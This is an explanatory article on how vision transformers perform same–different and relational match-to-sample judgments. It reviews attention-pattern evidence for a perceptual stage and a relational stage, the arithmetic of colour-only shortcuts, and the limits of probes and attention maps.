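# How vision transformers judge whether two objects are the same or different: testing for a perceptual stage and a relational stage

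## Background: the same–different judgment and the two-stage proposal

A same–different judgment is a decision about whether two things match. In the simplest version for a computer vision model, an image shows two small coloured shapes on a white background, such as a red circle and a red square, and the model has to answer "same" or "different". The right answer for this pair is "different" because the shapes do not match, even though the colours do. People make such judgments all the time without noticing. Counting the plates on a table, for example, requires recognising each one as another plate. Experimenters have found that bees, ducklings and crows can make these judgments too, but neural networks that classify photographs very well have often done badly at them.

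In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) studied how the successful models make this judgment. They looked inside vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and process them through a series of layers, and proposed that some of these models work in two stages. In the early layers, the perceptual stage, information moves mostly within each object, and the network forms a disentangled representation, which encodes shape and colour separately so that one can change without the other. In the later layers, the relational stage, information passes between the objects and the network compares them. They found this pattern in several pretrained models, though not all, and nobody had designed the models to work this way.

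### Inside a vision transformer

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a patch token. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, took the design almost unchanged from language models, using patches in place of words. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. In the base-sized model, the most relevant size here, each token is a list of 768 numbers. The network adds a learned vector to each token to encode the patch's position. Without this vector, the patches would have no order. An extra token, the classification token, doesn't represent any patch. It gathers information from the other tokens, and after the last layer a small classifier uses it to produce the answer.

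The base model has twelve layers. Each layer has an attention part, in which tokens exchange information, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes every token by itself. Both parts add their output to what is already there. If $z_{\ell-1}$ stands for the tokens as they enter layer $\ell$, then, leaving out a normalisation step before each part,

$$z'_\ell = z_{\ell-1} + \text{Attention}(z_{\ell-1}), \qquad z_\ell = z'_\ell + \text{MLP}(z'_\ell).$$

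A token's vector is therefore a running sum of everything the layers have written to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream. They studied language models, but a ViT has the same additive structure. Because the stream has hundreds of dimensions, layers can keep different information in different subspaces, meaning sets of directions that one can read or replace separately from the rest. A token could thus hold an object's colour and shape without the two interfering. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, even if nothing uses it any more.

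Attention runs in several heads at once, twelve per layer in the base model. Within a head, every token $i$ yields a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each a vector of 64 numbers computed from the token. The head multiplies the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$ and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{64})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{64})}.$$

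The head then computes the weighted sum $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ for token $i$, and another matrix maps this sum back into the residual stream. Queries and keys determine which tokens the information comes from, and values determine its content. When $A_{ij}$ is large, token $i$ "attends to" token $j$.

Because the MLP processes each token separately, the model needs attention to compare two objects. Attention could move information directly from one object to the other, or it could move information from both to the classification token or a patch of empty background, and the comparison could happen there.

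Most of the models in the 2024 experiments went through pretraining on a large image collection first, and only then through fine-tuning, that is, further training on the same–different tasks. Lepori and colleagues compared five kinds of pretraining, along with a model that started from random weights:

- Supervised ImageNet training: the model learns to name the category of each labelled photograph, as in the work of Dosovitskiy and colleagues.
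- CLIP: the model learns to match images with their accompanying texts, using the 400 million pairs that *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes.
- DINO: a "student" network learns, without labels, to reproduce a "teacher" network's output on different crops of the same image, a method from Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*.
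- DINOv2: Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, add a second exercise, in which the student must match the teacher on patches hidden from the student, and use 142 million selected images.
- Masked autoencoding (MAE): He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, hide a large share of the patches, for example 75 per cent, and train the model to reconstruct the missing pixels.

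The models differ in the amount of training data as well as in the training method. CLIP was trained on about 300 times as many images as the DINO and MAE models in the comparison, so a difference between two models may not come from the method.

### The two tasks

In the discrimination task, each image contains two objects. The correct answer is "same" if they match in both shape and colour, and "different" otherwise. If $s_i$ and $c_i$ are the shape and colour of object $i$, the answer is "same" exactly when $s_1 = s_2$ and $c_1 = c_2$.

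In the relational match-to-sample task (RMTS), the model judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The display pair always sits in the top left corner of the image, and the sample pair sits somewhere else.

| Objects in the display pair | Objects in the sample pair | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| same | same | same |
| different | different | same |
| same | different | different |
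| different | same | different |

The second row confuses people on a first reading. Two mismatched pairs count as "same" because both show the relation "different".

In RMTS, the objects affect the answer only through whether each pair matches. Two red circles in the corner and two blue squares elsewhere call for the answer "same", although no object in one pair resembles any object in the other. If a green star replaces one of the blue squares, the answer becomes "different". If a yellow cross then replaces one of the red circles, the answer is "same" again, although no two of the four objects match. Knowing whether one pair matches is not enough, because the answer also depends on the other pair. A model that gets all four combinations right for arbitrary objects must therefore, in some form, work out whether each pair matches and then combine the two results. It could combine them by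 counting matching pairs (none or two means "same", one means "different"), but it would still have to judge each pair first. This intermediate judgment makes RMTS much harder than discrimination. Many species manage discrimination, while animals and children under six struggle with RMTS.

### Why accuracy cannot identify the algorithm

Lepori and colleagues start from the hypothesis that, for discrimination, the model extracts the shape and colour of each object, compares the two shapes and the two colours, and answers "same" if both match. Other procedures would give the same answers. The images draw on 16 shapes and 16 colours, which makes 256 possible objects and 256 matching pairs. A model could store those 256 pairs, call everything else "different", and score 100 per cent without any general representation of sameness. Or it could measure how alike the two objects look overall, without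 separating colour from shape.

Success on objects that were absent from training rules out the stored list, but many networks have failed that test. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) describes a 2022 study by Puebla and Bowers of convolutional networks, the older standard design for vision. The networks did well on same–different images resembling their training images, but their performance dropped sharply on a family of images that looked quite different, although the relation to be judged was the same. Success on new objects is harder to interpret than failure, because the network could still be using the overall-likeness procedure. With a pretrained model, it is also often unclear which objects are new, because outsiders cannot inspect the training data.

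Animal researchers ran into this problem earlier. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) recall in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that some animals solved match-to-sample tasks by responding to entropy, a measure of how varied a set of items is. A pair of identical items has an entropy of 0 bits, and a pair of different items has an entropy of 1 bit. An animal or a network that only matched the entropy of the two pairs would be right in all four rows of the table, so its answers would not reveal that it was using entropy.

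Low scores are also ambiguous. Vegner and colleagues point out that one part of a system may hold well-organised representations that a later part fails to use. If a model has a perceptual stage and a relational stage, we cannot tell from a low score which one failed.

The remaining evidence has to come from inside the network, and the two basic ways to get it are probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from the model's internal vectors. For example, a probe might use the tokens of one pair in an RMTS image at some layer to classify whether the pair matches. If it does well on fresh images, the vectors contain that information. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers intervene by changing the vectors during processing and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

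Lepori and colleagues apply both to RMTS. The trained probe gives them a direction in the residual stream that represents "different". They add this direction to the tokens of a matching pair. If the model relies on it, the rest of the network should treat the pair as mismatched, and the final answer should flip. As a control, they add the direction for "same" to a matching pair, which should not change the answer.

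The distinction matters because probes succeed rather easily. Vegner and colleagues cite work in which probes recovered properties that were irrelevant to the model's task. They also describe a transformer that failed on a new kind of problem even though its vectors contained the variables it needed. Such cases are unsurprising because the residual stream is additive, so information can remain there long after the model last uses it. Interventions provide stronger evidence, but an artificial change can put a model in a state that no real image would produce, and its behaviour in that state may be a poor guide to how it normally works.

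### The dispute over abstract relations

Researchers have long disagreed about whether a neural network can compute a relation independently of the things it relates. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", a property they called systematicity. They explained it by proposing that thoughts consist of reusable parts, which the mind can rearrange. Someone who had only memorised a phrase book might know one sentence and not the other. They expected perception to be systematic too, and predicted that animals able to learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle could generally also learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square. They argued that neural networks did not explain why such abilities occur together, and were at best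 a way of implementing a system of symbols.

Sameness is a slightly odd case for this argument because swapping the two objects changes nothing. Systematicity here involves replacing the objects instead. A model that can tell that two red circles match should also be able to tell that two green stars match, without learning each case separately.

In 2023 Brenden Lake, who also worked on the 2024 ViT experiments, and Marco Baroni argued that a new training method had let a transformer meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, reply that the resulting model performs poorly on rules even slightly outside its training range, and that good performance would not be enough in any case. They imagine a group of minds whose language has just four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A lookup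 table with four entries would reproduce that language perfectly, but it would not explain why every one of these minds has all four sentences and no others.

On this view, internal evidence from ViTs counts for more than a high score would, because separate codes for shape and colour, feeding a comparison that works for any object, would look much like reusable parts. Such evidence would still not refute Fodor and Pylyshyn. They could reply that the network happens to implement a symbolic procedure, and some pretrained ViTs show the two stages while others do not, which suggests that the architecture alone does not guarantee them. Lepori and colleagues are also measured in their NeurIPS 2024 abstract, where they write of "somewhat abstract" relations.

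### The order of the tests

Someone testing a new model would begin with the images and the model's scores on the task, because they could learn little about how the task is done from the inner workings of a model that cannot do it. They would then look at attention patterns, which take little compute and show roughly at which layer attention shifts from within objects to between them.

Finding two phases of attention does not establish what either phase computes. To test the perceptual stage, researchers transplant only the colour or only the shape of an object from one image into another and check whether the model's answer changes to match. An object may also cover several patches, so the network must first represent which patches belong together. This is known as object binding. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) examines it partly with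 an image of two identical red cars, a third red car of another brand and a red boat.

To test the relational stage, researchers can fill the shape or colour subspace with contents that no real object produced and check whether the comparison still works. Together with the probe and the intervention on "same" and "different", this test gives evidence about whether the comparison is independent of the particular objects. Training models with extra pressure towards one stage or the other helps show whether a fault in either stage predicts poor generalization, especially to new combinations of familiar shapes and colours.

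The last step is to look for the same organisation in vision-language models, which pass the output of an image encoder to a language model that writes the answer. *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) reports that early layers in these models group images by their objects and late layers group them by their relation. Its match-to-sample task differs from the one defined above. The model sees two sample images and chooses between a picture with new objects in the same pattern and a picture with the same objects in a broken pattern. The experimenters record which picture the model prefers and count neither choice as an error.

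## Preparing the images and models, and what accuracy can show

The choice of images determines which tests a researcher can run later and which shortcuts would let a model score well. Lepori and colleagues used every combination of 16 shapes and 16 colours. The set contains a blue circle and a red square as well as a red circle, so a researcher who transplants "blue" into the red circle knows exactly which object should result. Photographs of household objects would not allow this, because it is unclear what a kettle with the shape of a shoe should look like.

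### The objects and their placement

In an earlier study by several of the same researchers, "same" meant identical down to the pixel. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) acknowledged in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* that, under this definition, a model might succeed by checking whether small patches, or even single pixels, match, without comparing whole objects.

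The 2024 images block that route by making each colour a probability distribution. Each pixel of a red object has a red value sampled from a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean 233 and standard deviation 10, and green and blue values sampled from Gaussians with means of 30 and 90 and the same standard deviation. Every object has newly sampled values in every image, so two red circles never match pixel for pixel. But averaged over 400 pixels, the red value of such an object varies by only about $10/\sqrt{400} = 0.5$, so the noise barely affects a model that compares average colours.

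The objects sit at random, non-overlapping positions, and each is shifted by a few random pixels within its allotted space. Without this jitter, two matching objects would line up with the patch grid in the same way, and the model could compare them patch by patch.

The training, validation and test sets hold 6,400 images each, half of them "same", so a model that gives one answer every time scores 50 per cent. For models trained on all 256 objects, the test images show objects from training in new placements with new pixel noise. The mismatched pairs are also mostly new, since 3,200 "different" training images can show at most a tenth of the possible mismatches. But only 256 matching pairs exist, so the 3,200 "same" training images show each pair they include an average of at least 12 times. A model could therefore pass this test by memorising the matching pairs. Tartaglini and colleagues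 had guarded against that by splitting the 1,600 objects in each of their datasets into separate groups for training, validation and testing.

The display pair is always in the top left corner of an RMTS image, which identifies the objects that belong together. Without this cue, an image with two red circles, a blue square and a green star would be ambiguous. The answer would be "different" if the circles formed a pair, but "same" if each circle were paired with one of the other objects. Because the position is fixed, the task doesn't test whether a model can work out the pairs from any other cue.

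### Fitting the objects to the patches

Lepori and colleagues placed the objects so that they fit the patch grid. Each object lies inside a single patch in a model with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and inside a block of four patches in models with patches of 16 or 14 pixels. The objects measure roughly 28 by 28 pixels, or 21 by 21 for DINOv2, the only model in the comparison with 14-pixel patches.

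Patch alignment makes the later interventions practical, because an experimenter who wants to replace the colour of one object has to know which tokens hold that object and nothing else. In a photograph, one patch may contain the edge of a cup, a piece of the table and part of a spoon, so the experimenter can't know in advance which object's colour its token holds. With aligned images, the experimenter can list the one or four tokens for each object before running the model. Interpretability methods for language models usually assume separate, meaningful inputs such as words, and alignment gives an image something similar.

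Aligning the objects with the patches leaves out much of the perceptual problem. A model with 32-pixel patches receives each object in one token, so it never has to assemble the object from parts. A model with 16-pixel patches has to combine four tokens, but always in the same two-by-two arrangement. Objects never overlap, vary in size or share a patch. A model could therefore have a clear perceptual stage on these images and still be poor at finding objects in ordinary scenes. Lepori and colleagues also built a photorealistic test set, which gives evidence about generalization, but they did their interventions on the aligned images.

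### Fine-tuning and the scores

The researchers trained each model on one of the two tasks for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set. They used AdamW, a standard optimisation method, with a learning rate of one millionth, and tried two schedules for lowering that rate. One multiplied it by 0.95 at each step, and the other cut it when progress stalled for 40 epochs. They kept the version with the best validation accuracy and evaluated it on the test set.

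The two test scores are easier to compare with a little arithmetic. Suppose a model misjudges a single pair with probability $e$, its error rate in discrimination. In RMTS, two such mistakes cancel out. If the mistakes are independent, the four combinations of pairs are equally common and the final step is faultless, the expected RMTS accuracy is

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2.$$

The last column of the table shows this formula applied to the discrimination scores that Lepori and colleagues report for models trained on all 256 objects.

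| Pretraining | Discrimination | RMTS | RMTS expected from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 99.3% | 98.3% | 98.6% |
| DINOv2 | 99.5% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| ImageNet | 97.5% | 89.3% | 95.1% |
| DINO | 95.6% | 87.7% | 91.6% |
| MAE | 98.0% | 93.4% | 96.1% |
| None (from scratch) | 80.5% | 50.1% | 68.6% |

CLIP and DINOv2 come close to the expected figure. The other models lose more accuracy on RMTS than their errors on single pairs would explain. The extra loss could come from combining the two judgments, or from four objects being harder to handle than two. The comparison is rough because each score comes from a separately fine-tuned copy of the model.

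The model trained from scratch seems to fail in two different ways. On discrimination it reached 95.9 per cent on its training images but 80.5 per cent on the test images, which means much of what it learned did not carry over. On RMTS it scored only 49.2 per cent even on the training images, so it never learned the task. The training recipe may be partly responsible. A learning rate of one millionth suits fine-tuning a network that already works, but a network starting from random weights may need larger steps. However, Tartaglini and colleagues searched over rates from one ten-thousandth down to one hundred-millionth for each kind of model, and their from-scratch ViTs still could not get above chance on new examples of irregular closed outlines. The recipe is therefore unlikely to be the only cause.

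Small gaps in the table don't support a ranking. The difference between 98.0 and 97.5 per cent is 32 images out of 6,400, and Lepori and colleagues report no error bars. Random variation between training runs can be much larger than this difference. In the 2023 study, five runs of the best model differed only in their random seed, and one generalized substantially worse than the others.

### How far colour alone would get a model

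A model could do very well on discrimination without using shape. The 256 objects form $256 \times 255 / 2 = 32{,}640$ mismatched pairs. For each of the 16 colours, $16 \times 15 / 2 = 120$ pairs share that colour and differ in shape, for a total of 1,920. Another 1,920 share a shape and differ in colour, and the remaining 28,800 differ in both.

Now take a model that answers "same" whenever the colours match. It gets every "same" image right. Among the "different" images it fails only on the 1,920 pairs that share a colour, or one in 17. With half the images "same", its accuracy is

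$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \tfrac{1{,}920}{32{,}640}\right) \approx 97.1\%.$$

A model that compared only shapes would get the same score. In RMTS, either model would score about 94.3 per cent by the formula from the previous section, which is more than the ImageNet, DINO and MAE models achieved.

These figures are calculated from the stated design, not measured in the 2024 experiments, and they assume that every mismatched pair was equally likely to enter the dataset. The published description fits that assumption. Lepori and colleagues generated all possible pairs, then took a random subset in which each object appears at least once, and they describe no step that adds extra pairs differing in a single property. Anyone reusing the dataset can check this with the released code by counting how many of the 3,200 "different" test images show two objects of the same colour.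 Uniform sampling would give about 188. If the count is much larger, judging by colour alone would be less than 97 per cent accurate.

Vision transformers take this kind of shortcut. In one of the 2023 datasets, "different" objects differed in shape, colour and texture all at once, so any one property was enough to solve the task. Tartaglini and colleagues then tested the models on pairs that matched in only some properties. A ViT trained from scratch was 91 per cent accurate on the ordinary test. It classified 86 per cent of pairs that matched only in colour as "same", compared with 15 per cent of pairs that matched only in shape.

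The CLIP-pretrained ViT was right on 100 per cent of the ordinary test images, but it answered "same" for 89 per cent of pairs with matching colour and texture but different shapes. When fine-tuned on plain grey shapes, the same pretrained network made this error on 2 per cent of pairs. It could evidently learn to compare shapes, but did so reliably only when the objects in the training images could differ in no other way. The 2024 training set contains some pairs that differ in shape alone, so its models needed information about shape to classify those pairs correctly. If sampling was uniform, though, such pairs made up only about 3 per cent of the images.

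*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports a more extreme case with a different task. A small ViT learned to name four shapes from training images in which texture usually predicted the shape. It scored 100 per cent on test images with the usual textures and 3.8 per cent on images where texture and shape conflicted.

The remedy is to score the awkward pairs separately or to rebuild the images so that the shortcut stops working, as Minegishi and colleagues did in their 2026 experiments on vision-language models. One of their two answer pictures mixed shapes while the other used a single shape, so a model could have picked the right kind of picture without considering the relation. When they rebuilt the mixed picture with a single shape, the accuracy of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, went from 89.3 to 89.6 per cent, so it had evidently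 not relied on the cue. The 2024 discrimination task could similarly be scored separately for mismatches in shape only, in colour only and in both.

Such a breakdown would still not reveal that a model was judging overall similarity. Tartaglini and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP ViT on black outlines of irregular shapes, and it scored 97.7 per cent on handwritten characters and 96.7 per cent on photographs of objects. But accuracy fell to about 52 per cent when the "different" images paired a character or a photographed object with its own mirror image, because the model called nearly all of these pairs "same". It also called nearly all pairs of rectangles with slightly different proportions "same". Tartaglini and colleagues infer that the model answers "same" whenever two objects are similar enough, with a threshold suited to the outlines it was trained on. The 2024 objects are quite distinct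 from one another, so such a threshold could separate them well.

### What MAE's 98 per cent leaves open

The model pretrained by masked autoencoding (MAE) made about 128 errors on the 6,400 discrimination images, an accuracy of 98 per cent. Comparing colour alone would produce about 188 errors, assuming uniform sampling, so MAE probably uses shape at least some of the time, though not necessarily often. If all 128 errors fell on mismatched pairs of the same colour, where only shape distinguishes the objects, MAE would be wrong on about two thirds of those pairs. DINOv2 scored 99.5 per cent, so in the same worst case it would be wrong on about one in six. A score that high is hard to reach without comparing both colour and shape most of the time, whereas MAE's score is compatible with a model that mostly compares colour.

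MAE's result shows that the model can handle new positions and fresh pixel noise, which rules out comparing raw pixels. The test included no unfamiliar objects, so it gives no evidence about them. There is stronger evidence that CLIP generalises to unfamiliar objects. Its 32-pixel version, trained on all 256 objects, scored 95.8 per cent on discrimination and 90.5 per cent on RMTS with entirely new shapes and colours, which memorised pairs cannot explain.

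The score also can't show whether MAE works in two stages. MAE did slightly better than the ImageNet model on discrimination and clearly better on RMTS, but Lepori and colleagues found a loose version of the two-stage attention pattern in the ImageNet model and none in MAE. MAE may use a different procedure that suits these images, or it may extract and compare the same properties without doing the two steps in separate layers.

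## Finding the two stages in attention patterns

If a model works in two stages, its attention should be mostly within each object in early layers and between the objects in later layers. Researchers can check this by recording the attention weights as the model processes ordinary images, without changing anything inside the model.

### Scoring a head as local or global

Lepori and colleagues give each attention head a score between 0 and 1. A score near 0 marks a local head, in which the tokens of an object attend almost only to tokens of the same object. A score near 1 marks a global head. They record every head's attention on 500 "same" and 500 "different" images. For each object $o$, they compute the share of attention that goes from its patches to patches outside it:

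$$g_o = \frac{1}{|T_o|} \sum_{i \in T_o} \sum_{j \notin T_o} A_{ij}.$$

Here $T_o$ is the set of patch tokens that contain the object, and $A_{ij}$ is the weight with which token $i$ attends to token $j$. The sum excludes the classification token. The head's score for each image is the larger of the two objects' shares, and its final score is the mean over the 1,000 images.

Here is the calculation for one head and one image, with invented numbers:

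| Attention from | To its own patches | To the other object | To the background | Share outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Blue square | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The image's score is the larger share, 0.30. If the 1,000 image scores average 0.27, the head's score is 0.27, which makes it fairly local. The example drops the classification token and rescales the remaining shares to add up to 1, which the paper doesn't explicitly describe.

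Taking the larger share matters when a head attends mainly in one direction. Suppose the circle's tokens send 90 per cent of their attention to the square, while the square's tokens send 5 per cent of theirs outside the square. The average would be 47.5 per cent, but the larger share is 90 per cent, so the head counts as global. This is sensible because a comparison is possible as long as one object's tokens receive information from the other's.

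A high score is weaker evidence than a low one. In a model with 16-pixel patches, an object covers 4 of the 196 patches. A head that spread its attention evenly over the image would send 192/196, or 98 per cent, outside the object. It would look strongly global without favouring any part of the image. A head can get a low score only by concentrating its attention on the object's 4 patches.

### Four kinds of attention

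To see where the outside attention goes, Lepori and colleagues split it up by destination:

- Within-object attention goes to other patches of the same object. It equals 1 minus the share outside.
- Within-pair attention goes to the object that the first one has to be compared with.
- Between-pair attention, which exists only in RMTS, goes to the objects of the other pair, for example from a display object to a sample object.
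- Background attention goes to patches that contain no object.

Each curve shows the highest value that any of a layer's twelve heads reaches for one kind of attention. At a given layer, the curves can describe different heads, so their values needn't add up to 1.

CLIP with 16-pixel patches is the clearest case. The paper numbers its twelve layers from 0 to 11. In the model fine-tuned on discrimination, local heads dominate the first half of the network and global heads take over around layer 6. Within-object attention peaks at layer 3, within-pair attention at layer 6 and background attention at layer 10. In the RMTS model, within-object attention also peaks at layer 3, followed by within-pair attention at layer 5, then between-pair attention and finally background attention. A model that judged each pair first and then compared the two judgments would produce this order.

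The within-pair peak is the most informative part of this result because a head must single out the other object to attend to it strongly. Evenly spread attention would put about 2 per cent on that object and about 96 per cent on the background, so strong background attention can occur without such selection.

CLIP with 32-pixel patches has its within-object and within-pair peaks at the same layers. In this model each object fits inside a single token, so within-object attention can only be a token attending to itself. The pattern therefore shows only that the model is slow to start passing information between objects.

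### Four heads in CLIP

The curves summarise hundreds of millions of attention weights. To show what individual heads do, Lepori and colleagues picked four at random from different depths of the discrimination model and plotted their attention on one image. The two objects have four tokens each, so each plot is an 8 by 8 grid.

In layer 1, head 5 links tokens from left to right within each object, and other heads link them from right to left or from top to bottom. Lepori and colleagues describe these as low-level comparisons between parts of an object. By layer 5, direction no longer matters, and in head 9 every token of an object attends to all of that object's tokens. The researchers take this to mean that the model now represents the whole object.

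One layer later, in head 11 of layer 6, the tokens of each object attend instead to those of the other object, so a comparison could take place there. For head 6 of layer 10, Lepori and colleagues suggest that the model uses object and background tokens for storage, possibly of the decision itself. This interpretation is the least secure because the grids include only the eight object tokens and leave out the background.

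This example illustrates the pattern well, but it covers only four of the 144 attention heads on a single image. When the same analysis was done on the model trained from scratch, the attention patterns were hard to interpret in any layer.

### Which models show the stages

| Pretraining | Images (millions) | Attention pattern |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 | Two clear stages |
| DINOv2 | 142 | Two stages, less clean |
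| ImageNet | 14.2 | Two stages, loosely |
| DINO | 1.28 | Local and global heads mixed throughout |
| MAE | 1.28 | Local and global heads mixed throughout |
| None (from scratch) | 0 | Almost no local heads on discrimination |

In DINOv2, every kind of attention spikes in layer 0. Lepori and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model, which was pretrained on images of 518 by 518 pixels, has to interpolate its position vectors to handle images of 224 by 224. They exclude the spike when they locate the peaks. On RMTS, within-object attention peaks at layer 3, within-pair attention at layer 8 and between-pair attention in the last layer. The order matches CLIP's, but the comparison comes later, and background attention is fairly high throughout.

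### Measuring by object instead of distance

The shift from local to global attention was already known. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) measured how far each head attends. They averaged the pixel distance between a patch and every patch it attends to, weighted by attention, over 5,000 images. In models pretrained on 300 million images, the lowest layers had both short-range and long-range heads, and the highest layers had only long-range ones.

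Distance is a poor guide to whether attention stays within an object, though. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the 3 by 3 block of patches around each token is extremely local by distance. But an object that fills a 2 by 2 block accounts for only four of those nine patches, so if the object is away from the edge of the image, 5/9 of the attention goes outside it, and the head's object score is 0.56. When two objects sit side by side, a head that compares them may attend no further than the next patch, so it would also count as local by distance.

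Scoring attention by object therefore connects it to the steps of the task, which scoring by distance can't do. But scoring by object requires knowing which patches hold which object, whereas distance can be computed for any photograph.

Even the object score doesn't establish that a head recognises objects. On a blank white background, a head that attended to nearby coloured patches would look local. A head that attended to patches of similar colour would look local on some "different" images but link the two objects on "same" images. The published scores average over both kinds of image, which could hide this difference. Scoring the two sets of 500 images separately would be an easy way to check.

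### Is pretraining scale the cause?

The three models with the most pretraining data show the stages and the others do not. Lepori and colleagues conjecture that the reason is scale rather than the training objective, but the match could be a coincidence. If three of the five pretrained models showed the stages for reasons unrelated to scale, there would be a one in ten chance that they were the three with the most pretraining data.

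The bigger problem is that the models also differ in training objective, and no objective was used with both a small and a large dataset. DINO and DINOv2 come closest to a fair comparison, since both use the student–teacher method and their datasets differ in size about a hundredfold. But DINOv2's additional training with hidden patches might itself encourage local processing, and DINOv2 also uses smaller patches.

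Lepori and colleagues base the conjecture on Raghu and colleagues' finding that two larger architectures, ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14, had short-range heads in their early layers after pretraining on 300 million images but not after training on ImageNet alone. However, the appendix to that 2021 paper shows that the smaller ViT-B/32 learned to attend locally from ImageNet alone. The 2024 experiments used base-sized models, so this result counts against the idea that such models need hundreds of millions of images to learn local attention. It isn't decisive, because ViT-B/32 divides an image into only 49 patches, while most of the 2024 models use 196.

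Local attention can also appear with far less data. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, trained a small eight-layer ViT from scratch on CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 tiny training images. They measured mean attention distance as a fraction of the image diagonal. Evenly spread attention would score about 0.4. The most local head scored 0.316 with basic training and 0.008 with a more modern recipe. They traced the effect to CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, by adding and removing the recipe's components one at a time. Scores were at most 0.024 in every version with CutMix and above 0.21 in every version without it. They suggest that having to classify from partial views of an object pushes the network towards local features.

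There is also evidence that the training objective affects attention patterns. *Teaching Matters* (2022) compared ViTs trained with different kinds of supervision and found that the order and proportion of local and global heads varied greatly. In their last layers, CLIP, DINO and supervised models had only long-range heads, while MAE had heads with a wide range of attention distances. That fits the 2024 finding that MAE lacks a clean relational stage. It doesn't explain why DINO, which resembles CLIP in attention distance, showed no stages when its attention was scored by object after fine-tuning.

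Scale may still matter. To test this, someone would have to train one architecture with several objectives, each on small, medium and large samples of the same images, and then score the attention heads. The results from the six models of 2024 are consistent with the conjecture but aren't enough to distinguish it from competing explanations.

### What attention weights leave out

Attention weights show which tokens a head attends to, but not what information its values carry. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) uses this distinction in studying heads that separate individual objects. Two heads could have identical within-pair attention even if one carries colour and the other position.

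The size of the value vectors matters too. Suppose a token puts 95 per cent of its attention on a background patch whose value vector has length 0.1, and 5 per cent on the other object, whose value vector has length 10 (these numbers are also invented). The background contributes a vector of length 0.095 and the object one of length 0.5. The head's output comes mostly from the object, although the attention map shows little attention there.

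*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews experiments that showed this gap in practice. In 2019, Jain and Wallace found that very different attention patterns could produce identical predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that removing the tokens with the most attention often had little effect, while removing tokens with little attention sometimes caused severe failures.

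Attention to a token can also build up before the model's output depends on that token. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) studied registers, which are extra tokens that stand for no part of the image. Attention from the classification token to the registers grew gradually from the middle layers, but classification came to depend on them abruptly, in the last two layers. Similarly, the within-pair peak at layer 6 suggests where to look for the comparison but doesn't prove that it happens there. A two-stage pattern also doesn't guarantee a correct comparison, since DINOv2 shows one even on photorealistic images that it judges at chance level.

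A more direct test would take the heads with the strongest within-pair attention, replace each head's output with its average output, and check whether accuracy drops sharply. Lepori and colleagues leave identifying the exact heads and MLPs involved to future work.

### What late background attention may mean

After layer 6 in CLIP, nearly all the outgoing attention from object tokens goes to the background, which is plain white in these images. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the processing may have moved into register tokens in the background. They draw on *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023), which found that large ViTs reuse some background patches as working memory. About 2 per cent of the tokens in the largest DINOv2 model had roughly ten times the usual norm, or vector length. These tokens came from patches that closely resembled their neighbours.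 A probe recovered their position in the image 22.8 per cent of the time, against 41.7 per cent for ordinary tokens, but they held much more information about the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft, a classifier that saw only one such token was right 79.1 per cent of the time, against 17.1 per cent for an ordinary token. When Darcet and colleagues trained models with added register tokens, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared.

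A white background has many such patches, and the layer depth also fits. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) studied OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, a CLIP-style model of the same size. They found that the high-norm tokens appear after the MLP of layer 6 and that strong attention to them follows. Fewer than ten neurons seemed to drive the effect. Silencing those neurons cut the model's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20 per cent, while moving their activity to an extra token did no harm.

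This match also raises the possibility that the shift of attention to the background around layer 6 is a general property of CLIP-style models and has little to do with comparing objects, because Jiang and colleagues used ordinary photographs and a model with no same–different training. Scoring CLIP's heads before fine-tuning would help settle this.

The head score also leaves out attention from background tokens. Tokens read information from the tokens they attend to, so information moves from an object into a background token only when the background token attends to the object. The late pattern, in which object tokens attend to the background, could mean that they are reading information stored there, but it doesn't show how that information got there.

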